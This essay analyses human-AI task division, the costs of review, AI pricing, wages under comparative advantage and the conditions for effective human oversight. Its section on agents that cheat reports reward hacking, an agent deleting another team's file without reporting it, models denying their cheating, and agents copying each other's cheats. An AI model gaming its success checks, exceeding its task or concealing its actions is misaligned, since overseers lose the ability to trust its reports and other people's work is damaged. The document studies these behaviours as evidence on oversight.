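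*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for queues. In its model, a case should go to an expert only if the expected cost of the AI's error exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the extra waiting it causes. Suppose an expert takes six minutes per case and charges $6, and each waiting case costs 50 cents every six minutes. If no more cases arrive, sending a case to an empty queue adds 50 cents in waiting costs, while sending it to a queue of nine adds $5. If an AI error costs $400, a case is worth sending to the empty queue when the AI has more than a 1.6% chance of being wrong, but that threshold rises to 2.75% when nine cases are already waiting. The model assumes that experts are always right, which makes sending a case look better than it would be in practice.

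They also point out that the router learns the right answer only for the cases it sends to an expert. If the AI happens to do well on the first few cases of some type, the router may start accepting all its answers on that type, and no expert will then see that many of them are wrong. Their algorithm avoids this by treating the AI as unreliable at first and accepting its answers only as far as completed reviews justify. This is a good argument for continuing to send people a few cases that look safe.

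Routing a case to a person helps only if that person can do the task. In the model in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), people's skill matters more than the quality of the flag that warns them when the AI can't handle a case. The AI is right 80% of the time. A perfect flag raises accuracy to 82.8% if people have trained by following the AI. If they have trained by solving problems themselves, accuracy rises to 86.8% even with a flag that catches only 80% of the cases the AI can't handle and wrongly marks 20% of the others.

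### Which cases to automate, and what to show the person

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how best to divide a task between people and AI, then tested the result. They asked people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and paid them 35 cents for each right answer. People could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

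In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements people judged correctly when the AI's probability was x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so it is best to automate a case when that figure is higher than V(x). At a probability of 50%, the AI is no better than chance, and people were right 62% of the time. But when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than the AI alone.

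The advantage of this method is that V has to be measured only once. It can then predict the accuracy of many designs, without an experiment for each. In the second stage, the researchers tested five designs on about 2,000 new people, and the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The table leaves out one design and adds the AI alone. The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero:

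| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| Routing, person doesn't see the AI's probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Routing, person sees it | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Person decides everything and sees it | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The AI alone dominates both designs in which people decide everything. For every 100 statements, routing some to people without showing them the AI's probability removes 1.4 errors and takes about 27 minutes, or 19 minutes per error removed. Showing them the probability as well raises accuracy by another 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. So almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same one. Even an ideal combination of the AI's probabilities with people's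 own estimates would have reached only 75.3% accuracy.

Where the law or public opinion requires a person to make every decision, AI advice is well worth having, since it raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. In the design missing from the table, people saw only one of three probabilities (low, medium or high) and did just as well.

The fact-checkers rejected good advice mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, mainly gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Teaching people how good the AI is might therefore help radiologists but would do little for these fact-checkers.

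In August 2026 the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. Working alone, it was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by 0.4 points instead of 2.3. On the statements that people still handled, their advantage over the AI would fall from about five points to three.

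Even that may be too favourable to people. The calculation assumes that they do equally well on any statement given a particular probability, whichever AI assigned it. But the statements that a much stronger AI is still unsure about are probably harder for people too. Amin and colleagues point out that the assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on some of the same information. The answer key also has mistakes. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12.

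### Rare errors with very high costs

An average error rate counts a misspelt name and a ruinous payment equally. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 payments and makes 1,000 errors that cost $100 each, plus one that sends $5 million to a fraudster. Reviewing every payment costs $600,000. A reviewer who corrects 300 of the small errors saves $30,000, far less than the review costs. If she also has an even chance of stopping the large error, she saves another $2.5 million on average. She would then be worth employing even if she added 200 small errors instead of correcting 300. Review that adds errors can therefore pay for itself when some errors cost far more than others. A firm that a $5 million loss would bankrupt should be willing to pay even more for review than these averages suggest.

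A trial would probably not reveal any of this. A sample of 1,000 payments has about a 1% chance of including an error that occurs once in 100,000, so the reviewer would almost certainly look like a waste of money. Showing that the AI is safe without her is just as hard. Lijo points out that k checked cases without an error establish, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/k. It takes 352 error-free cases to show that the rate is below 0.85%, and about 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000.

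The 50% chance of stopping the fraud was also an optimistic assumption, since people who watch for rare events miss many of them. Irons and colleagues cite advice to keep automation low to moderate when the stakes are high, partly because a person who takes over after a failure may not know what has been happening. When the stakes are high, a reviewer can justify her wage with a smaller improvement, but she still has to improve the results.

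A better plan is to route payments by the amount at stake as well as by the AI's confidence. If the AI has a 15% chance of mishandling a $50 payment, the expected loss is $7.50. If it has a 0.1% chance of mishandling a $5 million payment, the expected loss is $5,000. A router that uses only confidence would send the $50 payment to a person and leave the $5 million payment to the AI. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 payments are above $50,000. A person could spend an hour on each, enough time to call the recipient, for a total of $12,000, which is a fiftieth of the cost of reviewing everything.

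This works only for disasters that the firm can recognise in advance by some feature, such as size. A fraudster who gets the AI to change a supplier's bank details doesn't need a large payment at first, and the request looks like a routine update to the supplier's records.

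## Wages, computing costs and comparative advantage

The insurer in these examples pays 10 cents for an AI decision and $60 an hour for a reviewer. In practice, the AI's cost is harder to work out than the reviewer's, because the computing bill is only part of it.

### What "a hundred times cheaper" leaves out

People often repeat OpenAI's hundredfold figure for its GDPval test as a claim about cost as well as speed. Margondai and colleagues point out that the figure counts only the computing needed to run the model, not the time people spend specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work.

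Suppose a firm needs a market summary that takes an analyst five hours at $60 an hour. One attempt by an AI uses $3 of computing, a hundredth of the analyst's $300, and half of the attempts are good enough. With made-up figures for everything else, the full costs might look like this:

| | AI | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Computing or wages for one attempt | $3 | $300 |
| Failed attempts | $3 | $0 |
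| Writing the instructions | $15 | $15 |
| Checking | $30 | $15 |
| Putting the result into the firm's systems | $15 | $5 |
| Hiring and training, per summary | $0 | $35 |
| Waiting for the result | $0 | $20 |
| Total | $66 | $390 |

The AI is only about six times cheaper, even though the analyst's column includes costs that a comparison of wages with computing would miss. People's time makes up $60 of the AI's $66 cost, so making computing free would hardly change the total. The firm could get much closer to the hundredfold figure by using every first draft unchecked, but half of those drafts wouldn't be good enough.

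### How fast the price is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

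The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and a study in which the cost of a right answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

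Investors may be paying for part of the fall in AI prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asks how the trend would look if it included AI companies' losses. It would probably look much the same, because if a company went from breaking even to charging half its costs, that would account for only a twofold fall in price.

The larger problem is that a benchmark question's price leaves out almost all of the human time in the table, because the question comes with its instructions and answer key. Cutting the computing cost of the market summary by a factor of 13, from $6 to 46 cents, would lower the firm's total cost by 8%.

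### Long runs and large bills

As models improve, people also give them longer jobs, which can use far more computing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate what models cost for each hour of human work they replace.

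A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. The models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, but much more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per attempt. Since it failed half the time on two-hour tasks, each success would cost about $480, twice as much as hiring the engineer.

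Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but doubts the figures for OpenAI's models because METR estimated them from the prices of an older model. The method probably also overstates hourly costs. A model with a two-hour horizon completes some much longer tasks too, and its budget has to cover those, so dividing that budget by two hours gives a higher hourly cost than that of a typical two-hour task.

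Results from 2026 are mixed on whether AI costs less than people. In the TasteVal research tasks, a run directed by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one directed by an expert. But on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, an acceptable result from Fable 5 could cost more than a professional's once failed attempts were counted.

In 2026, GitHub used AI agents for a much longer job, rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in another programming language. The agents produced more than 800,000 lines of code in 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI cost about $120,000 and the project took roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The engineer, Stephen Toub, estimates that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

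The $120,000 doesn't include the time of teammates who reviewed the work and built the code that connects the new software to other programs. GitHub's promotion credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) describes the teammates' contributions. Comparing the $120,000 with a team's wages for a year or two would also exaggerate the saving, because GitHub would probably have kept the old program without agents. A rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents", according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026).

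Even if three weeks of the engineer's time cost $30,000, computing would be 80% of the recorded bill, compared with 9% for the market summary. A rewrite needs unusually little specification and checking. Engineer's Codex explains that the old program serves as the specification, though agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Nobody read all of the new code. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $200,000, more than the AI did.

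The programming tool Bun got a similar rewrite, at an estimated computing cost of $165,000 (Willison, 2026). Its developers relied on a test suite with a million separate checks. In both projects computing costs were large, and the firms kept labor costs low by not having people read everything.

### The reviewer's growing share of the cost

When a person has to check every result, cheaper AI makes that person a larger share of the total cost. The table shows what happens to a claim with a $6 review as the AI's price falls:

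| AI's price per claim | Price with review | Reviewer's share | Claims per $1,000 with review | Claims per $1,000 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $12.00 | 50% | 83 | 167 |
| $0.60 | $6.60 | 91% | 152 | 1,667 |
| $0.06 | $6.06 | 99% | 165 | 16,667 |

Removing the reviewer saves $6 per claim in every row, so the break-even rule for review gives the same result each time. But the pressure to remove her grows as the AI price falls. A competitor without reviewers could charge half as much at the highest AI price and about a hundredth as much at the lowest, where a firm that kept its reviewers would lose any customer who cared mainly about price. Keeping her also reduces the number of claims the firm can handle with $1,000, by 84 in the first row and about 16,500 in the last.

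Cheaper AI doesn't make a human reviewer more useful. In Zanardelli's simulations of firms, the person still had to improve the result even as machines became more cost-effective.

### Comparative advantage when computing is limited

Comparative advantage is one reason to think people could keep working even if AI became better than they are at everything. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to show that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes every product more efficiently. The more efficient country has limited labour, so making more of one product leaves it less time to make others.

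In their discussion *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin describe a scenario in which people are like ants beside a far more capable AI. The AI might still trade with people because its time has other uses.

Suppose a firm has to analyse files and telephone customers. It has ten hours of computing a day and ten hours of human time:

| | Files analysed per hour | Calls per hour |
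|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is 100 times as fast as people at files and ten times as fast at calls. The firm must make 100 calls a day and wants to analyse as many files as it can. If the AI does everything, the calls take five hours and it analyses 500 files in the other five. If people make 20 of the calls, the AI makes the rest in four hours and analyses 600 files in the other six. If people analyse files instead, the total is 510 files.

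The two calls a person makes in an hour save six minutes of computing, which the AI can use to analyse ten files. The person could analyse only one file in that hour. If an hour of computing costs $200, those six minutes cost $20, so the firm gains from hiring people at any wage below $20 an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy on this principle. In it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do all valuable work by computer, given enough computing. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing still has other uses. In the long run, someone competing with AI earns:

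wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replace the person

If the person can do several kinds of work, the second factor is the most computing time they can save by doing any one of them. In the example, they save a tenth of an hour on calls and a hundredth on files, so people should make calls.

### If computing stops being scarce

The wage in this argument depends on the value of the computing that people save. If the firm had only 500 files to analyse and couldn't rent out its spare computing, the hour of computing that people saved would be worth nothing.

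Computing is scarce in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper limit and assumes they run on cheap models.

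A person's wage can also fall while computing stays scarce, because models may need less of it for the same work. If the AI learned to make 40 calls an hour, two calls by a person would save three minutes of computing time instead of six, and the highest wage the firm could pay would fall to $10. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a given benchmark score is falling six times faster than the price of computing, which suggests that models already need less computing for many tasks.

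Progress on other tasks has the opposite effect. If the AI learned to analyse 200 files an hour but got no faster at calls, the six minutes a person saves it would be worth 20 files instead of 10. So an AI that is better at everything can lower or raise a person's wage, depending on which tasks it improves at the most.

### If the wage is too low to live on

Comparative advantage can give a person's work some value without guaranteeing a wage that covers food and rent. In the example, a 13-fold fall in the cost of AI calls would reduce the highest wage from $20 to about $1.54. A minimum-wage law would then rule out the job, and hiring and training costs might too. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most horses' work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

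The wage can also be lower than the cost of replacing the person. If the firm had 60 hours of human time a day instead of ten, people could make all 100 calls in 50 hours. The rest of their time would be worth only one file an hour, so competition for the telephone jobs could push wages down from ten files an hour towards one. Restrepo similarly explains that AI might never take over some jobs because so many people can do them that wages are too low to justify using scarce computing.

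Restrepo, who has also advised Anthropic, is nevertheless optimistic about total wages. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, moving workers around cannot raise total output, so the group must already have been producing at least as much outside the zone. Total wages with AGI are therefore at least as high as they were before.

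The argument holds only if no resources other than computing and human skill are scarce. People in a zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and data centre operators might outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that total income from wages and land would still rise. But people who own no land would get none of the income from it. The result also concerns the total, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained. If progress depends mainly on new algorithms, Restrepo expects wages to rise or fall suddenly as AI learns particular tasks.

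Even when wages don't fall, workers' share of total income does. In the example, ten hours of human work save one hour of computing, so with ten hours of computing available, people contribute one-eleventh of the total, or 9%. With 100 hours of computing, they contribute 1%, though an hour of their work still saves six minutes. In Restrepo's model, this share approaches zero as computing grows, and nearly all income goes to the computers' owners.

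Ricardo's principle doesn't prevent this by reserving some kinds of work for people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which doesn't. Any bottleneck work left entirely to people would hold back everything else, so AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one generally produces both goods. In the example, the AI still made 80 of the 100 calls.

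### If the tasks can't be separated

The example also assumes that a person can take over a call without using any of the AI's time. The AI needs three minutes of computing to make a call itself, so if it also needs three minutes to brief the person and process their notes, handing over the call saves none of its time.

Passing work between people and AI can cost so much that AI takes over steps that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. Suppose an AI is good at the first and third steps of a job and a person is slightly better at the second. Giving the second step to the person requires two handovers, so it may be cheaper to let the AI do all three. In the paper's model, the benefits of better AI arrive suddenly, once it is good enough to handle a longer chain of steps.

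Comparative advantage is a reason to divide tasks or cases between people and AI, but not to have both work on the same one. When a person approves the AI's analysis of a file, the AI has already done its computing, so the approval frees no computing power for other work. However scarce computing power is, the reviewer is worth employing only if she removes enough errors.

### When automating some steps makes the others more valuable

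The steps of a job often depend on one another, so automating some of them can help the person who does the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces this idea to a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, a seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If every step has to go well for the result to be worth anything, the qualities of the steps multiply.

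Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks. The quality of each task is a fifth of the hours she spends on it, up to a maximum of 1, and the result is worth $1,000 times all three qualities. If she spends three hours on each, the result is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × $1,000, or $216. The table shows its value when a machine takes over some of the tasks and she divides her nine hours among the rest:

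| Machine's quality | Machine does one task | Machine does two | Machine does all three | Most the worker can add to the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $243 | $90 | $27 | $216 |
| 0.5 | $405 | $250 | $125 | $280 |
| 0.9 | $729 | $810 | $729 | $81 |
| 1.0 | $810 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

A machine with a quality of 0.5 does each task worse than the worker did, yet giving it one task nearly doubles the value of the result. The value she adds also increases from $216 to $280, so her wage could rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that simply adding up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

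But the gain doesn't last if the machine keeps improving. At a quality of 0.9 she adds only $81. If she costs $20 an hour, or $180 for the nine hours, the firm would keep her at a quality of 0.5 and dismiss her at 0.9. Gans and Goldfarb's result is about partial automation, so it doesn't contradict Restrepo's prediction about an economy where AI can do everything. Like comparative advantage, it describes people and machines doing different tasks, and it gives no reason to have a person repeat or approve the machine's work.

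A task can also become more valuable without raising the wage of the person who does it. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on wages depends on whether automation removes the parts of a job that need the most expertise or the least. If AI does a manager's scheduling and leaves the difficult decisions, fewer people can do the remaining work than if it makes those decisions and leaves the phone calls. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that in the second case, employment may rise while wages fall.

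These are models, and there is still little evidence from actual jobs. Margondai and colleagues found that experiments support moving people towards judgement and checking, but that this shift was barely visible in labour-market data.

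## Keeping people in the work for safety and skill

A firm that tries AI-only execution for a few months can find out what the AI costs and how often it goes wrong. But the trial will probably miss an accident that happens once in ten years, and it is too short to show whether staff will still know how to do the job by then. Two arguments for keeping people in the work are based on these long-term risks. The first is that people catch dangerous errors. The second is that people who stop doing a job forget how to do it, and newcomers never learn.

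The oversight argument has three premises:

1. AI systems make errors that matter.
2. A person in the work can catch those errors.
3. Catching them is worth what the person costs.

All three conditions have to hold for the same errors. A reviewer who corrects misspelt names does not help if the errors that matter are payments to fraudsters.

### Agents that cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, provides some of the best current evidence of errors that matter. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counted the runs in which the agent cheated by satisfying the measure of success without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash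 in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

Faisal also describes one of the cheats, in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

A cheat can do more damage than an open failure because it looks like success. Suppose an AI does 80 of 100 jobs properly, fails openly at 16 and cheats on four. If an automatic check rejects the 16 and passes the other 84, nearly 5% of the accepted work is bad. Asking the AI whether it cheated doesn't reliably help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

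It is less clear how much harm the cheating does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classed 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people rarely post about runs that went well, so the collection can't show how often agents cause severe harm. A more careful catalogue by METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it.

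So the first premise is true, at least for agents with access to things they can break. But Gray Swan's figures also suggest that choosing a model that cheats less would be a cheaper remedy than hiring a reviewer. A reviewer who stopped half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheats would still leave 31 in every 100 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would leave about one with no reviewer. The rates will differ on a firm's own tasks, but the firm should compare models before it hires a reviewer.

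### Green's case against human oversight

The second premise is the weakest. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and found that people mostly can't do the oversight assigned to them. They follow bad advice, and when they do override the algorithm, they often override good advice. Green also found that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and can blame that person when it fails.

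Some of the policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the person overseeing the algorithm can override it, understands it and doesn't rely on it too much. Green argues that requiring this doesn't make people able to do it. For example, telling a welfare officer not to over-rely on a score doesn't help her identify which scores are wrong.

The experiments on overrides mostly support Green. In four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, trained clinicians replaced more right answers than wrong ones when they overrode the AI. Governments have nevertheless kept the idea of a human in the loop. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that it is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, from the White House's policy framework to new state laws.

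### Consultants who left it to the AI

People can also fail to check the AI's work even when they have every chance to. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes a study in which 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment. They received interview notes and business data, could use GPT-4 as they wished, and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether it picked the right brand and how persuasive it was.

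About 27% of the consultants, whom the researchers call "self-automators", handed over all or nearly all of the task. They typically pasted all the data into one prompt and accepted the output. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of them changed nothing in that output and the rest made only superficial edits. So about one consultant in eight submitted GPT-4's memo unchanged, although they all knew that researchers were studying them. An employer would have seen a memo by a consultant with AI help, when the AI had effectively worked alone.

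Another 60%, the "cyborgs", went back and forth with the AI at every stage. The remaining 14%, the "centaurs", did the analysis themselves and asked the AI narrow questions. One centaur, for example, asked for the formula for a market's growth rate and did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Centaurs most often picked the right brand. That doesn't prove their method was better, because the consultants chose how to work, and the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. The consultants also used GPT-4, which is an old model. With a newer model that usually picks the right brand, copying its answer might have been the most accurate method as well as the fastest.

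The study is better evidence of how hard it is to tell real participation from nominal participation. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, point out that a firm can't tell them apart by counting edits. A consultant who argues with the AI for an hour and then accepts its final version leaves the same record as one who accepted the first version unread. Arguing with the AI doesn't fully protect against mistakes either. Some cyborgs asked it to check its own work, and its confident defence of a wrong answer persuaded them.

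### When oversight works

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes mostly from people who weren't given what they needed to do the job well. Green discusses one case that went better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, with help from a score that predicts the risk to the child. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff caught many of the errors. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score for their information.

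The case suggests that an overseer needs competence and some evidence of her own. She also needs time, a point Green has made about Google's automatic bans of Gmail accounts, where reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

A third condition is feedback on how earlier cases turned out. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) also call for this in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of research in several professions. They add that people whose only role is to click a button become complacent and lose track of what is going on.

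The overseer also needs the authority to stop the system, not only to reject a piece of its work. This matters when agents work in teams, because they can copy each other's cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting one submission leaves the example in place for the rest of the team, so the overseer has to be able to pause the agents and remove it.

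An AI reviewer could in principle have the same power to pause and remove, so Vaid's result doesn't support using a human reviewer in particular. A person can offer some independence if she looks at the case itself before she sees how the agents handled it.

Overseers can have competence, time, feedback and authority and still fail. The clinicians who overrode good advice were competent and free to decide. A firm therefore has to measure whether its overseers catch errors, for instance by planting known ones. Green proposes a similar requirement for governments, to replace a general rule that a person must be involved. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. If the reply is correct about how much the conditions matter, this is the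 right test, and many existing oversight jobs would probably fail it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess who should get credit. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

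- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 26 requires whoever uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

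Together, the two articles cover overseers' competence and authority. They don't set a minimum time per case, though "support" might include one, or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. They also don't require anyone to tell overseers how their earlier decisions turned out. An employer could arguably comply by appointing a trained person who has a stop button but catches almost no errors.

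As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to systems in the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The oversight duties stay the same. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only gained the EU time. Some of that time could be used to find out which kinds of oversight work.

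### What catching an error is worth

The third premise is about cost. Under the break-even rule for review, an overseer is worth paying only if the errors she prevents would cost more than her time. But the rule treats each error separately, and software tends to repeat its mistakes. An overseer who finds a mistake and can have its cause fixed also prevents the later repeats.

Take an insurer whose AI settles 1,000 claims a day. A fault makes it misread one clause in 1% of them, and each mistake costs $400, or $4,000 a day in total. A reviewer costs $6 per claim and notices 70% of the mistakes she reads:

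| | Cost of review per day | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Read every claim and correct mistakes | $6,000 | Saves $2,800 a day |
| Read 100 random claims and correct mistakes | $600 | Saves $280 a day |
| Read 100 random claims and get the fault fixed | $600 | Ends the fault after about two days |

Having a reviewer correct claims one at a time loses money, whether she reads all of them or a tenth. Having her audit a sample pays for itself quickly if someone acts on what she finds, because once a fault appears, each day's sample has about an even chance of exposing it. She may find nothing for months before then, and customers may notice a mistake first if it costs them money.

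Auditing a sample of actions won't prevent a single disaster, such as the deletion of a file that nobody can restore, so an overseer has to approve actions like that beforehand. A sensible arrangement would require approval only for the few actions that are both damaging and irreversible, and audit a sample of the rest. This takes far less human time than approving everything. The argument for oversight supports this arrangement, but it gives little support to having a person approve every routine result.

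### The ironies of automation

The people who audit the sample have to be able to do the job themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that were too hard to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that usually does the job better than she could, and take over when it fails. Research on the vigilance decrement shows that people are bad at watching for long. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than normal operation.

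Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. She also saw that this problem was hard to see at first, because the operators of the early automated plants had learned by running them by hand. Their successors would not have that experience.

Research on airline pilots supports part of this. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who relied on automation could still fly well by hand but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills that someone overseeing an AI agent needs most.

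### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors still did some examinations without AI. In those, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. If a loss of skill caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in six more of every 100 patients they examined without AI.

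Margondai and colleagues summarise several published objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of their searching. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if doctors had become less skilled.

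One of the study's figures also fits the first objection. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, again fewer than the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Either using the AI made them worse even while it was running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. A randomised experiment could settle this by having some doctors work with AI for a year and others without it, then testing them all on the same recorded examinations.

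In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still described the field evidence for loss of skill from AI as consisting of this one contested study, the research on pilots, and some small or correlational findings. On the other side, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematics. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a consultant who pastes everything into a chatbot makes no such decision. Margondai and colleagues consider this difference a reason for concern, though an unconfirmed one.

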